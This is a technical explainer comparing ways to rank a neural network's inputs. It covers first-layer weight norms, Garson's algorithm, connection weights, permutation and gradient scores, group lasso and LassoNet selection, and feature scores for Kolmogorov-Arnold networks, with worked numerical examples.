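# Ranking a neural network's inputs by its first layer, compared with permutation and gradient-based importance

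## What does it mean for an input to be important to a network?

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a predictive model, such as a neural network, by how much they matter. A hospital might train a network to predict which critical-care patients will survive from their age, blood pressure and existing illnesses, and want to know which inputs the network depends on most. Researchers can look at the size of each input's parameters in the network's first layer. They can also scramble one input's values and measure how much worse the predictions get (permutation importance), or compute how steeply the output responds to a small change in each input (gradient-based scores). These methods can rank the same network's inputs differently. Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the methods, but much of it comes from "important" having more than one meaning.

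### A network with one hidden layer

Networks of this kind learn from examples, each of which pairs a list of inputs (or features) x1, ..., xd with a target y, the quantity to predict. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe this process, called supervised learning, as the search for a function with adjustable parameters whose output approximates the target on both the examples and new cases.

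A feed-forward network is one such function. Numbers pass through it in one direction, from the inputs to the output. With one hidden layer, the calculation has two steps:

h = φ(W1·x + b1)

f(x) = a·h + b2

The first step computes the hidden units h. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function φ to the sum. The matrix W1 holds these first-layer weights, with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. The second step multiplies each hidden unit by its output weight in a, then adds up the products and a final bias.

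The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* calls the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the most popular activation function. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The identity activation leaves every number unchanged. *Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that with the identity, the two sets of weights multiply out into a single linear formula, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can represent.

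A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and no biases. The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −2 and 1, and the output weights are 3 and 5. For x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the hidden sums are 1 and −3. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the output is 3·1 + 5·0 = 3. With the identity activation, the output would be 3·1 + 5·(−3) = −12, and the network would reduce to −7x1 + 2x2.

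Training sets the weights. A loss function, such as the average squared difference between output and target, measures how wrong the network is. An algorithm repeatedly calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) describes this calculation, which uses the chain rule to work backwards from the output layer to the first.

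Many researchers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training then minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies the penalty only to the weights of the two layers, while *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) also applies it to the biases. Under weight decay, a weight that does nothing to lower the loss shrinks towards zero.

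### Why researchers look at the first layer

Input j affects the output only through its outgoing weights, which make up column j of W1. If the whole column is zero, the network ignores that input, whatever the later weights are. Weights in later layers don't correspond to individual inputs in this way, because each hidden unit already mixes all the inputs. The first layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network has the same correspondence with the inputs, but with a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight.

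The size of an input's column in the first-layer weight matrix seems a natural measure of its importance, much as people read the coefficients of a linear regression. Weight decay makes this more plausible, because if useless weights shrink, the large ones that remain should belong to useful inputs. Anyone with the weights can also compute this score quickly, without data.

If an input's column of first-layer weights is all zeros, the input has no effect on the network's output, but an input with a large column can also have little or no effect. For example, if two hidden units respond identically to an input and their output weights are 1 and −1, their responses cancel. Even if a score captured the network's behaviour perfectly, we would still have to define importance.

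### Four meanings of importance

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what would make an input unimportant. Their answer depends on whether the question is about the function, the accuracy of predictions, the data, or cause and effect. Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the inputs, raise a further question. Four meanings of importance matter most for ranking a network's inputs.

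Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes, usually measured by the size of the slope, |∂f/∂xj|. Computing the slope at a given point requires only the function, not targets or other data. In the ReLU network above, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the output rises by 3 for each unit of x1 and falls by 3 for each unit of x2. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the other hidden unit is active, and the slopes are −10 and 5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.5, both hidden units output zero, so both slopes are zero, although the function depends on both inputs elsewhere. Raskutti and colleagues therefore distinguish three versions of the claim that an input has no effect: the output never depends on it, the output does not depend on it near a given example, or the slope at that example is exactly zero. Each version implies the next, but not the one before.

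Reliance is how much accuracy the model loses without the input's information. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" to make clear that they meant a model's dependence on an input for accurate prediction. Their test replaces the input's values with values from other, independently drawn examples. This keeps the input's overall distribution but breaks its link with everything else. Reliance is then

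expected loss with the input scrambled ÷ expected loss with the input intact.

A value of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means scrambling leaves it unchanged. Other researchers subtract the two losses instead of dividing them.

One can also remove an input by training a new model without it. This measures how much worse the best available model would do without the input, whereas scrambling measures how much worse this particular model would do. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) applies both tests to a model that predicts daily bike rentals from 12 inputs, using 731 days of data. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records ranked in the top six on both tests, but in different orders.

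Attribution is how much of one prediction the method credits to each input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the narrow problem of decomposing a single prediction. Most methods split the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction f(x′), so that the credits φ1, ..., φd satisfy

f(x) − f(x′) = φ1 + ... + φd.

The reference x′ might set every input to zero or to its average. For a linear model, the natural split credits each input with its coefficient times its difference from its reference value. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that this is the only split for a linear model that meets a few common requirements on attribution methods.

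Attribution can rank inputs in the opposite order from sensitivity. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums placed in two investments. Sensitivity ranks the second investment higher because an extra dollar there adds $10 to the final capital, compared with $1.05 in the first. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. These contributions also depend on the reference used for comparison. Compared with someone who put $90,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the same investor gains nearly equal amounts from the two, $10,500 from the first and $10,000 from the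 second.

An input xj is relevant if it is statistically dependent on the target y in the data, meaning that knowing xj changes the probabilities of different values of y. This definition does not involve a trained model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts it as a tentative definition of an important feature.

An input can be relevant because it is informative on its own or because it adds information to the other inputs. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a target that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Knowing one coin leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines the target. A doctor may care about both kinds of relevance. Learning which biomarkers go with a disease requires the association of each biomarker alone, while deciding whether a test is worth running when the other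 results are already in requires knowing what it adds to them. Ewald and colleagues warn that no single score can give insight into more than one type of association.

A network may ignore an input that is related to the target if it gets the same information from other inputs, and it may use an unrelated input to clean up noise. For this reason, *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for computing importance scores, cautions that scores based on loss are not general measures of statistical dependence.

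An input can be important in any of the four senses without causing the outcome that the network predicts. A symptom may help a network predict a disease, and changing the recorded symptom may change the network's output. But Haufe and colleagues point out that treating the symptom does not necessarily cure the disease. Causal claims need assumptions about how the data were generated, and a trained network does not provide them.

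Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested these distinctions on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system defined by three known equations. They trained a network to forecast it, and the network explained 99.99 percent of the variance in held-out data. They also derived separate reference answers for sensitivity and for attribution from the equations. They found that the families of methods measure different things, and that there is no single "true" explanation. More surprisingly, the network's scores could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network responds to its inputs as the real system does.

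Raskutti and colleagues conclude from the same kind of disagreement that researchers should not benchmark two methods against each other unless both target the same notion of relevance. This rule seems right to me as a default, though a method can still fail to measure the notion it targets, and comparisons can reveal that.

### Scores for one prediction and for a whole dataset

A local score describes one prediction, and a global score describes the model as a whole. In the hospital example, a global method gives age one score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. (Ancona and colleagues use the same two words differently, with "local" for sensitivity and "global" for attribution.)

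Sensitivity and attribution are usually local at first. Researchers make them global by averaging over the dataset, and the choice of average can change the result. For the function f = x1·x2, the slope with respect to x1 is x2. If x2 averages zero, so does the slope, and x1 appears to have no effect. Averaging the absolute or squared slopes keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, but it discards the sign of the effect. Higgs and colleagues found that this sign most sharply distinguished their families of methods.

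Reliance is normally global because it is a comparison of average losses. The weights in W1 are the same for every example, so a score that uses only W1 is always global and cannot show that a network depends on blood pressure for one patient and on age for another.

### A linear example

Even without hidden layers or interactions, two reasonable scores can disagree. Consider the model

f = 3x1 + x2,

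and suppose that the target follows this formula exactly. The inputs are independent bell curves centred on zero. The standard deviation of x1 is 1 and that of x2 is 10, so x2 varies ten times as much.

The slopes are 3 and 1, so x1 ranks first by sensitivity. Scrambling x1 gives each example the value x1′ from another, which puts the prediction off by 3(x1′ − x1). The difference between two independent draws of x1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 9 × 2 = 18. Scrambling x2 produces an error of x2′ − x2, whose variance is 100 + 100 = 200, so x2 ranks first by reliance.

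Fisher and colleagues derive a general formula for linear models. When the inputs are independent and the coefficients are correct, it reduces to a rise in squared error of 2 × coefficient² × variance. Retraining without the input gives rises half as large, 9 and 100, because the best retrained model uses the input's average in its place instead of a random value.

| Meaning | Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
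| Sensitivity | size of the slope | 3 | 1 |
| Reliance | rise in squared error after scrambling | 18 | 200 |
| Attribution | average size of the credit, with zero as reference | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| Relevance | squared correlation with the target | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The attribution row shows averages, and individual examples vary. When x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the prediction is 7, and x1 is credited with 6 of it. x1 receives more credit than x2 in about 19 percent of the dataset, even though x2 receives much more on average.

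Whether sensitivity and reliance disagree depends on the spread of the data. The two inputs tie on reliance when the standard deviation of x2 is 3, and below that x1 ranks first on both scores. If x2 had ten times the variance of x1, rather than ten times the standard deviation, the errors would be 18 for x1 and 20 for x2, so x2 would still rank first on reliance, but by much less.

This model is also a network with one hidden unit, the identity activation, first-layer weights of 3 and 1, and an output weight of 1. Here the first-layer weights are the slopes, so ranking the inputs by those weights puts x1 first. But if x2 were recorded in units ten times as large, its weight would change from 1 to 10 and it would rank first, even though every prediction, and the reliance on each input, would stay the same.

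## How are inputs ranked from first-layer weights?

Researchers have four main ways to rank inputs from first-layer weights: the column norm, Garson's algorithm, connection weights and a variance-based score. The variance-based score needs a record of how the weights changed during training. The others need only the trained weights, and one small network is enough to compare them:

h1 = φ(3x1 + x2)

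h2 = φ(3x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

In the formulas below, wkj is the weight from input j to hidden unit k, and ak is the weight from hidden unit k to the output. In this network, the first-layer weights are (3, 3) for x1 and (1, −1) for x2, and the output weights are 1 and −1.

### The column norm

The column norm is the length of the column of weights leaving an input:

column norm of xj = √(w1j² + w2j² + ...).

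The score is √(9 + 9) = 4.24 for x1 and √(1 + 1) = 1.41 for x2, so x1 ranks first, with three times the score of x2.

*Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge* (2010) gives the reasoning behind such scores. To build prior knowledge about feature importance into a network, it first defines the network's dependency on a feature as the slope of the output with respect to that feature. Because this slope varies from one example to the next, the paper then assumes that a network that depends more on a feature has a higher average absolute weight for it in the first layer, the only layer where features have a direct role. It also acknowledges that weights "are not necessarily a proper measure of importance".

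The column norm leaves out everything after the first layer. If both output weights in the example were zero, the output would always be zero, but the norms would still be 4.24 and 1.41. The norm also depends on each input's scale, which *Normalization Influence* criticizes in weight-based methods generally.

### Garson's algorithm

G. David Garson published an algorithm in 1991 that divides each hidden unit among the inputs. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* explains the idea: inputs with larger connection weights transfer stronger signals, so they should matter more to the model. The algorithm has three steps:

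1. For each input j and hidden unit k, multiply the absolute weights on the path to the output, |wkj|·|ak|.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each input's product by the sum of the products for all inputs. This gives the input's share of that unit.
3. Add up each input's shares across the hidden units, and scale the totals so that they sum to 100 percent.

In the example, the products at h1 are 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The shares at h2 are the same because Garson's algorithm ignores signs. It therefore assigns 75 percent of the importance to x1 and 25 percent to x2.

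The algorithm seems to use both layers, but the output weight cancels in the second step:

|wkj|·|ak| ÷ Σi |wki|·|ak| = |wkj| ÷ Σi |wki|.

Every hidden unit counts equally, however little it contributes to the output, because the output weights cancel out. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, point out this cancellation and warn that it can misrepresent the inputs' contributions. It also occurs in NeuralNetTools, a widely available package for the statistics language R, whose *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the output weights and then divides them out again.

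Papers also use the name "Garson" for different formulas. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* gives the shortened version, which uses only first-layer weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies by |ak| after computing the shares, so the output weight still affects the result. Ding and colleagues call this the modified Garson algorithm. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives another formula, with squared weights. A percentage from "Garson's algorithm" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

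### Connection weights

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, described a score that keeps the signs of the weights:

connection weight of xj = Σk wkj·ak.

For x1 the sum is 3·1 + 3·(−1) = 0. For x2 it is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert explain in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that the signs of the weights matter because an input's overall importance should be lower if it raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. Garson's algorithm takes absolute values, so both effects increase the importance it calculates.

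The connection weights method also works for deeper networks, where it multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. Garson's algorithm applies only to networks with one hidden layer and one output. The connection weights method's importance scores have no fixed scale, and NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* advises against comparing them between models. Olden and colleagues' simulations favoured connection weights, but those in Fischer's *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015) favoured Garson's algorithm.

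| Score | Does it use later layers? | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column norm | No | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Garson | No, because the output weights cancel | 75% | 25% |
| Modified Garson | Yes, but without signs | 75% | 25% |
| Connection weights | Yes, with signs | 0 | 2 |

With the identity activation, the example's output is (3x1 + x2) − (3x1 − x2) = 2x2, so x1 has no effect. Only the connection weights are right, and they equal the function's slopes exactly. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that for any network of this shape with linear activations, multiplying the two layers' weights gives the coefficients of a linear model.

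### The same weights with ReLU

With ReLU, x1 does affect the output of the example network. When x1 is large enough, both hidden units are active and the output is still 2x2. When x1 is negative enough, both units output zero and x2 has no effect.

| x1 | Output when x2 = 1 | Output when x2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

The connection weight of 0 for x1 is therefore wrong. The formula for the slope, which Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, use to build statistical tests, explains the error. For a network whose output layer only adds up the weighted hidden units, it is

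∂f/∂xj = Σk ak·φ′(zk)·wkj,

where zk is the sum that enters hidden unit k and φ′(zk) is the slope of the activation function there. Connection weights set every φ′(zk) to 1. With ReLU, this slope is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the connection weight equals the true slope only where all the hidden units that matter are active. At x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, only h1 is active, and the output rises by 3 for each unit of x1.

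The column norm and Garson's algorithm are also misleading for this network. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the target equals the network's output. Shuffling x1 then raises the mean squared error by 1.46, while shuffling x2 raises it by 3.46. The mean absolute slope of the output is 0.61 for x1 and 1.00 for x2. Both measures rank x2 first, whereas the column norm and Garson's algorithm rank x1 first by a factor of three. Connection weights get the order right but give a score of zero to an input that affects the output.

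This conclusion could change with different data, even if the weights stayed the same. If 3x1 were larger than the absolute value of x2 in every example, both hidden units would always be active, and x1 really would have no effect on the predictions.

### A trained network where the scores disagree

Ding and colleagues trained a network to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes the colour from a dye, and published its weights. The network has six hidden units and three inputs: the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of the dye and the concentration of the reaction's product. They scaled all three inputs to run from −1 to 1, so differences in units don't explain the disagreement between the scores. The column norms below follow from their published weights, and the other scores are theirs.

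| Input | Column norm | Garson | Modified Garson | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme ratio | 6.3 | 20.9% | 55.0% | 28.0 |
| Dye | 33.4 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 10.2 |
| Product | 14.7 | 26.7% | 7.2% | −3.6 |

The enzyme ratio comes last on the two scores that use only the first layer and first on the two that also use the output weights. Most of the difference comes from one hidden unit, which has an output weight of 12.8, while the other five output weights are all below 0.7 in absolute value. The enzyme ratio accounts for 60 percent of the incoming weight at this unit, but only 4 to 22 percent at each of the others. Garson's original algorithm counts all six units equally. The column norm ranks the dye first mainly because of a single weight of −32.2, which leads to a hidden unit with an output weight of only 0.15.

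Ding and colleagues conclude that the enzyme ratio is the most influential input. The modified formula is better than the original here, but it still leaves out the biases. The hidden unit with the large output weight has a bias of 5.0, and the inputs can only move its sum between 1.2 and 8.8. If its activation function is S-shaped, like the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the function is nearly flat over most of that range, so the unit's output might vary much less than its large output weight would imply.

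*Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021) deals with this problem by measuring how much each hidden unit varies in the data. The importance of a unit is the standard deviation of its weighted output, ak·hk, divided by the standard deviation of the network's predictions. Multiplying this by wkj distributes the unit's importance among the inputs. In a model of bike rentals with 116 hidden units, only 13 units had more than 2 percent of the importance of the top unit. Garson's original algorithm would have given the other 103 the same influence as those 13. This correction needs data as well as weights.

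Irrelevant inputs can also have large connection weights. Kingston and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise. They gave a network the previous 15 values. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which were not in the formula. None of the three correct inputs had a connection weight above 1.4 in size. The network's error was 0.542, nearly the same as the 0.544 of a network with only the correct inputs, so the error did not show that the ranking was wrong.

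To find such inputs, Kingston and colleagues adapted a test that retrains the network many times on shuffled targets. The shuffling destroys any real relationship, so the connection weights from these runs show how large a score can get by chance. An input passes if its original score is larger than 95 percent of its scores from the shuffled runs. After four rounds of testing and removing inputs, only the three correct ones remained. The test makes the score more trustworthy, but it requires extra training, and avoiding that was the score's main practical advantage.

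### Measuring how much the weights moved

The variance-based score, which C. R. de Sá published in 2019, starts from the idea that the weights of an important input change more during training. It combines this movement with the final weights:

score of xj = Σk (variance of wkj during training) × |final wkj|.

For example, a weight that equals 0, 1 and 2 after three passes through the training data has a variance of 1 and a final size of 2, so it adds 2 to its input's score. A weight that equals 2 after every pass has a variance of 0, so it adds nothing. Multiplying by the final size also limits the score of a useless input whose weights start large and decay to almost 0.

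De Sá's code, published on GitHub as *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks / Deep Learning*, tracks only the first layer. Later layers affect the score only by influencing how the first-layer weights change during training. The code calculates the variance from the weights at the end of each pass, so any change made to them in the first pass and then kept does not count as movement. It also rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An input that scores 0 therefore ranks lowest, but the network may still use it.

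A notebook on GitHub describes a simpler score called Most Squares, which adds up the squared differences between each input's initial and final weights. A weight that changes during training but returns to its initial value adds nothing to Most Squares, but it adds to de Sá's score unless that value is zero. Neither score can be computed from the finished network alone, because Most Squares needs the initial weights and de Sá's score needs the weights from throughout training. The *neural-feature-importance* package on PyPI therefore records the weights while the network trains.

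### Training that removes inputs

Researchers can change the training so that it sets whole columns of weights to zero, rather than interpret the weights that ordinary training produces. Weight decay rarely sets a whole column to zero, because the pull of its squared penalty weakens as a weight approaches zero.

Group lasso penalises the column norms themselves, without squaring them:

loss + λ × (sum of the column norms of W1).

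The pull towards zero then stays equally strong however short the column gets. A common way to apply the penalty is to shorten every column by a fixed amount at each training step, and to set any column already shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 1, the column (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the column (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0).

The ordinary lasso penalises the absolute value of each weight separately. It would turn the column (3, 0.4) into (2, 0), which removes one weight but keeps the input in the network. Dinh and Ho (2020) make the same objection in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*. They note that an input drops out only when all its connections reach zero together, and the ordinary lasso is not designed to do that.

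Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, control the columns through a second route from the inputs to the output. Their network adds a linear model to an ordinary feed-forward network g:

f(x) = θ1x1 + ... + θdxd + g(x).

Training minimises the loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the θj, while keeping the absolute value of every first-layer weight from input j at or below M·|θj|. If θj reaches zero, all of those weights must be zero too. The constant M sets how much nonlinearity each input may have. Only the linear model remains when M = 0, and the constraint has almost no effect when M is very large.

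After each ordinary training step, LassoNet solves a small optimisation problem for each input to apply the penalty and enforce the condition. Suppose M = 1 and the penalty for the step is 1. An input with θj = 0.3 and first-layer weights of 0.2 and 0.1 has all three values set to zero. An input with θj = 2 and first-layer weights of 3 and 0.5 keeps its θj, but its larger weight falls from 3 to 2. Lemhadri and colleagues start with all the inputs and gradually increase λ until none remain, which also gives an order in which the inputs drop out. Starting with few inputs and adding more led to worse predictions.

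Lemhadri and colleagues tested this on a dataset of Boston house prices with 13 real inputs, to which they added 13 noise inputs. The test error was lowest with 13 inputs selected, of which 12 were real and one was noise. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023) adapts the method to clustering, where there are no targets.

Input gates are a simpler alternative. In *Embedded Methods for Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, Varma (2020) multiplies each input by its own trainable weight, or gate, which starts at 1. He then sets the smallest gates to zero in several steps, training between steps so that the network can adjust. On handwritten digits, a network using 10 percent of the pixels reached 94.1 percent accuracy when Varma chose the pixels in four steps and 87.7 percent when he chose them in one. The older paper *Skeletonization*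 attaches a similar coefficient to each unit of a network to estimate how much the error would rise without that unit.

### What a zero column guarantees

If inputs enter a network only through its first layer, an input has no effect on the output when its column of first-layer weights is exactly zero, whatever the data, activation function or number of layers. LassoNet also has a linear skip connection from the inputs to the output, so θj, the skip connection's weight for input j, must be zero as well. With M = 0, every first-layer column in a LassoNet is zero, but the skip connection can still use all the inputs.

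A large column doesn't guarantee that the network uses an input, because its effects can cancel out. An important input can also have a small column, since a first-layer weight of 0.001 followed by an output weight of 10,000 gives a slope of 10. This matters because many training algorithms produce columns that are almost but not exactly zero. Dinh and Ho followed a common convention and discarded inputs with column norms below 0.001. The guarantee for zero columns doesn't apply to such a network until those small columns are set to zero, which may change its predictions.

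The guarantee describes what the network does, and a network can ignore an input it should have used. Dinh and Ho asked when training would remove the right inputs. They studied a version of group lasso with two rounds of training. The first round, with or without a group lasso penalty, gives a rough estimate of each column. The second round divides the penalty on each column by its estimated norm raised to a power γ. With γ = 2, this divides the penalty by 4 for a column with an estimated norm of 2, and multiplies it by 10,000 for one with an estimated norm of 0.01.

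Dinh and Ho proved that this method is consistent. As the number of training examples grows, the probability approaches 1 that the irrelevant inputs have columns of exactly zero and the relevant inputs do not. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The targets come from a network with one hidden layer and tanh activation, plus random noise, and the trained network has the same number of hidden units.
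- The network behind the targets has no redundant hidden units. Each unit has incoming and outgoing weights that are not all zero, and no two units are copies or mirror images of each other.
- The inputs can take any combination of values within a bounded region, which rules out perfectly correlated inputs.
- The training finds the weights that minimise the penalised loss.

If no hidden units are redundant, two tanh networks of the same size that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their hidden units and in sign changes that cancel out. Neither difference affects which columns are zero, so the function determines which columns are zero. By contrast, in the example with the identity activation, the function is the same whether x1 has the column (3, 3) or (0, 0), so no amount of data could show which column is correct. Dinh and Ho call feature selection ill-defined in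 such cases.

Their theorem separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, but it doesn't establish how the norms of the remaining inputs are ordered or how many examples are enough. In simulations with 1,000 examples, all the methods they tried kept the relevant inputs, but ordinary group lasso failed to remove the irrelevant ones once the targets contained noise. The two-round method did best when both rounds used a group lasso penalty, although it too made more mistakes as the noise increased.

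Dinh and Ho also applied that version to a survey of 170 couples, about half of them divorced, with 54 statements about their marriages as inputs. In 100 runs, the method selected five of the statements more than 75 times each and the others fewer than 50 times each. Networks with only those five statements predicted divorce with 98.1 percent accuracy, compared with 97.7 percent for networks with all 54. The other statements may still be related to divorce, even though leaving them out did not reduce accuracy. Because the selection varied between runs on the same data, a zero column from a single run is weak evidence that an input is irrelevant.

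A second paper by Dinh and Ho, *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extended the theorem to deeper networks and dropped the ban on redundant units. Without that ban, many different sets of weights can produce the correct function, and some have nonzero columns for irrelevant inputs. A group lasso penalty in the first round steers training towards weights where those columns are zero, because setting them to zero lowers the penalty without changing the function. The proof requires analytic activation functions, which are smooth enough to equal a power series around every point. Tanh is analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero.

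## How are inputs ranked from first-layer learned functions?

Each connection in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve, called an edge function, so an input's score has to measure the size of its curves. Researchers have measured how large a curve's output is, how large its parameters are, and how much of it reaches the network's output. These scores can disagree, and most can rank an input that has no effect above one that does.

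### What a KAN layer computes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, introduced the networks in their current form. With one hidden layer, the calculation is

hk = ψk1(x1) + ψk2(x2) + ... + ψkd(xd)

f(x) = g1(h1) + g2(h2) + ...

Here ψkj is the edge function from input j to hidden unit k, and gk is the edge function from hidden unit k to the output. Each unit only adds the values it receives. For example, a single hidden unit can represent exp(sin(πx1) + x2²). Its two incoming edge functions are sin(πx1) and x2², and its outgoing edge function is the exponential. For x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, the hidden unit equals 1 + 1 = 2 and the output is e² ≈ 7.39.

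The name comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region can be written in this form with 2n + 1 hidden units. The edge functions the theorem requires can be so jagged, though, that training may be unable to learn them. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed any number of hidden units and layers, hoping that smoother functions would then be enough.

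Each edge function has two parts:

ψ(x) = wb·silu(x) + ws·(c1B1(x) + c2B2(x) + ...).

The first part is a fixed curve, silu(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second is a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The spline is a sum of fixed bumps B1, B2, ..., called B-spline basis functions, multiplied by coefficients c1, c2, ... that are adjusted in training. Each bump is nonzero only over a short stretch of the input's range, so training can reshape the curve in one place without changing the rest. A spline with G intervals and pieces of degree k has G + k coefficients. Liu and colleagues usually use cubic pieces (k = 3), so five intervals give eight coefficients. When training starts, the spline is close to zero and the silu part produces almost all of the output.

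### Additive models

In an additive model, nothing follows the learned functions but a sum:

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd).

Each function then gives its input's whole contribution to the prediction, apart from a constant. If f2(x2) = x2², moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1, whatever the other inputs are. A plot of f2 therefore shows the full effect of x2 on the prediction.

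This no longer holds when the network has a hidden layer. The edge function for x2 in exp(sin(πx1) + x2²) is also x2², whatever the value of x1, but moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.63 when x1 = −0.5 and by 4.67 when x1 = 0.5.

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, build models from many single hidden units of this kind, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. They point out that a unit is an additive model if its outgoing function is the identity, and that a nonlinear outgoing function makes all of the unit's inputs interact. They can still work out each input's own effect by averaging over the other inputs. This takes little computation because a hidden unit depends on each input only through one edge function, so they need only the distribution of the rest of the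 unit's sum. In the example, if x1 is uniform between −1 and 1, moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2.18 on average.

Interactions between inputs account for the variance that individual effects leave unexplained. In Cheon and colleagues' models for 35 benchmark regression tasks, single-input and pairwise effects together explained a median of 99.2 percent of the variance in predictions. Plots of one or two inputs at a time would therefore describe most of these models well, but drawing them requires the outgoing functions as well as the first-layer ones.

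### The size of a function's output

Liu and colleagues measure the size of an edge function by its average absolute output over the data, which they call its L1 norm:

size of ψ = average of |ψ(x)|.

If x1 and x2 are uniform between −1 and 1, the size of sin(πx1) is 0.64 and the size of x2² is 0.33, so x1 ranks first. If an input has several edges, the sum of their sizes is the KAN counterpart of the column norm. Unlike the column norm, this sum has the advantage of not depending on the input's units, because changing the units stretches each edge function horizontally but leaves its outputs, and so its size, unchanged.

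Liu and colleagues mainly use these sizes to make networks smaller. During training, they penalise the sum of the sizes in each layer. They found that this was not enough to remove edges, so they also penalise the entropy of the sizes, which is lower when a few edges account for most of the total. For example, two edges of sizes 2 and 0 have the same total as two edges of size 1, but lower entropy. After training, they keep a hidden unit only if its largest incoming and largest outgoing edges both have sizes above 0.01. In one example, they trained a network with five hidden units to fit exp(sin(πx1) + x2²), and this rule removed all but one.

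The pruning rule checks both sides of a hidden unit, but the size of a first-layer edge depends only on that edge. Like the column norm, this size doesn't reflect what later layers do with the signal.

### The size of the spline coefficients

Akazan and Mbingui (2025), in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, proposed four scores for ranking inputs. Two of them use only the spline coefficients on the edges that leave an input:

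KAN-L1 = sum of the absolute coefficients

KAN-L2 = square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

For an input with coefficients of 3 and −4, the KAN-L1 score is 7 (the sum of the absolute values) and the KAN-L2 score is 5 (the square root of the sum of squares). Dividing each score by its total over all inputs makes the scores sum to 1. Both scores can be computed from the trained network without any data.

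Relative to KAN-L2, KAN-L1 gives lower values to inputs whose effect is concentrated in a small part of their range, although Akazan and Mbingui describe it as giving them higher values. The coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a KAN-L2 of 4, but their KAN-L1 scores are 4 and 8.

They justify KAN-L2 by arguing that, for standardised inputs and a regular grid, the squared score stays between two fixed multiples of the spline's average squared output, so a spline with large outputs can't have tiny coefficients. This doesn't guarantee the right order when two inputs have similar scores, because the ratio of squared score to average squared output can vary with the spline's shape. Both coefficient scores also leave out the silu part of the edge function, so they are zero for an input that affects the network only through that part.

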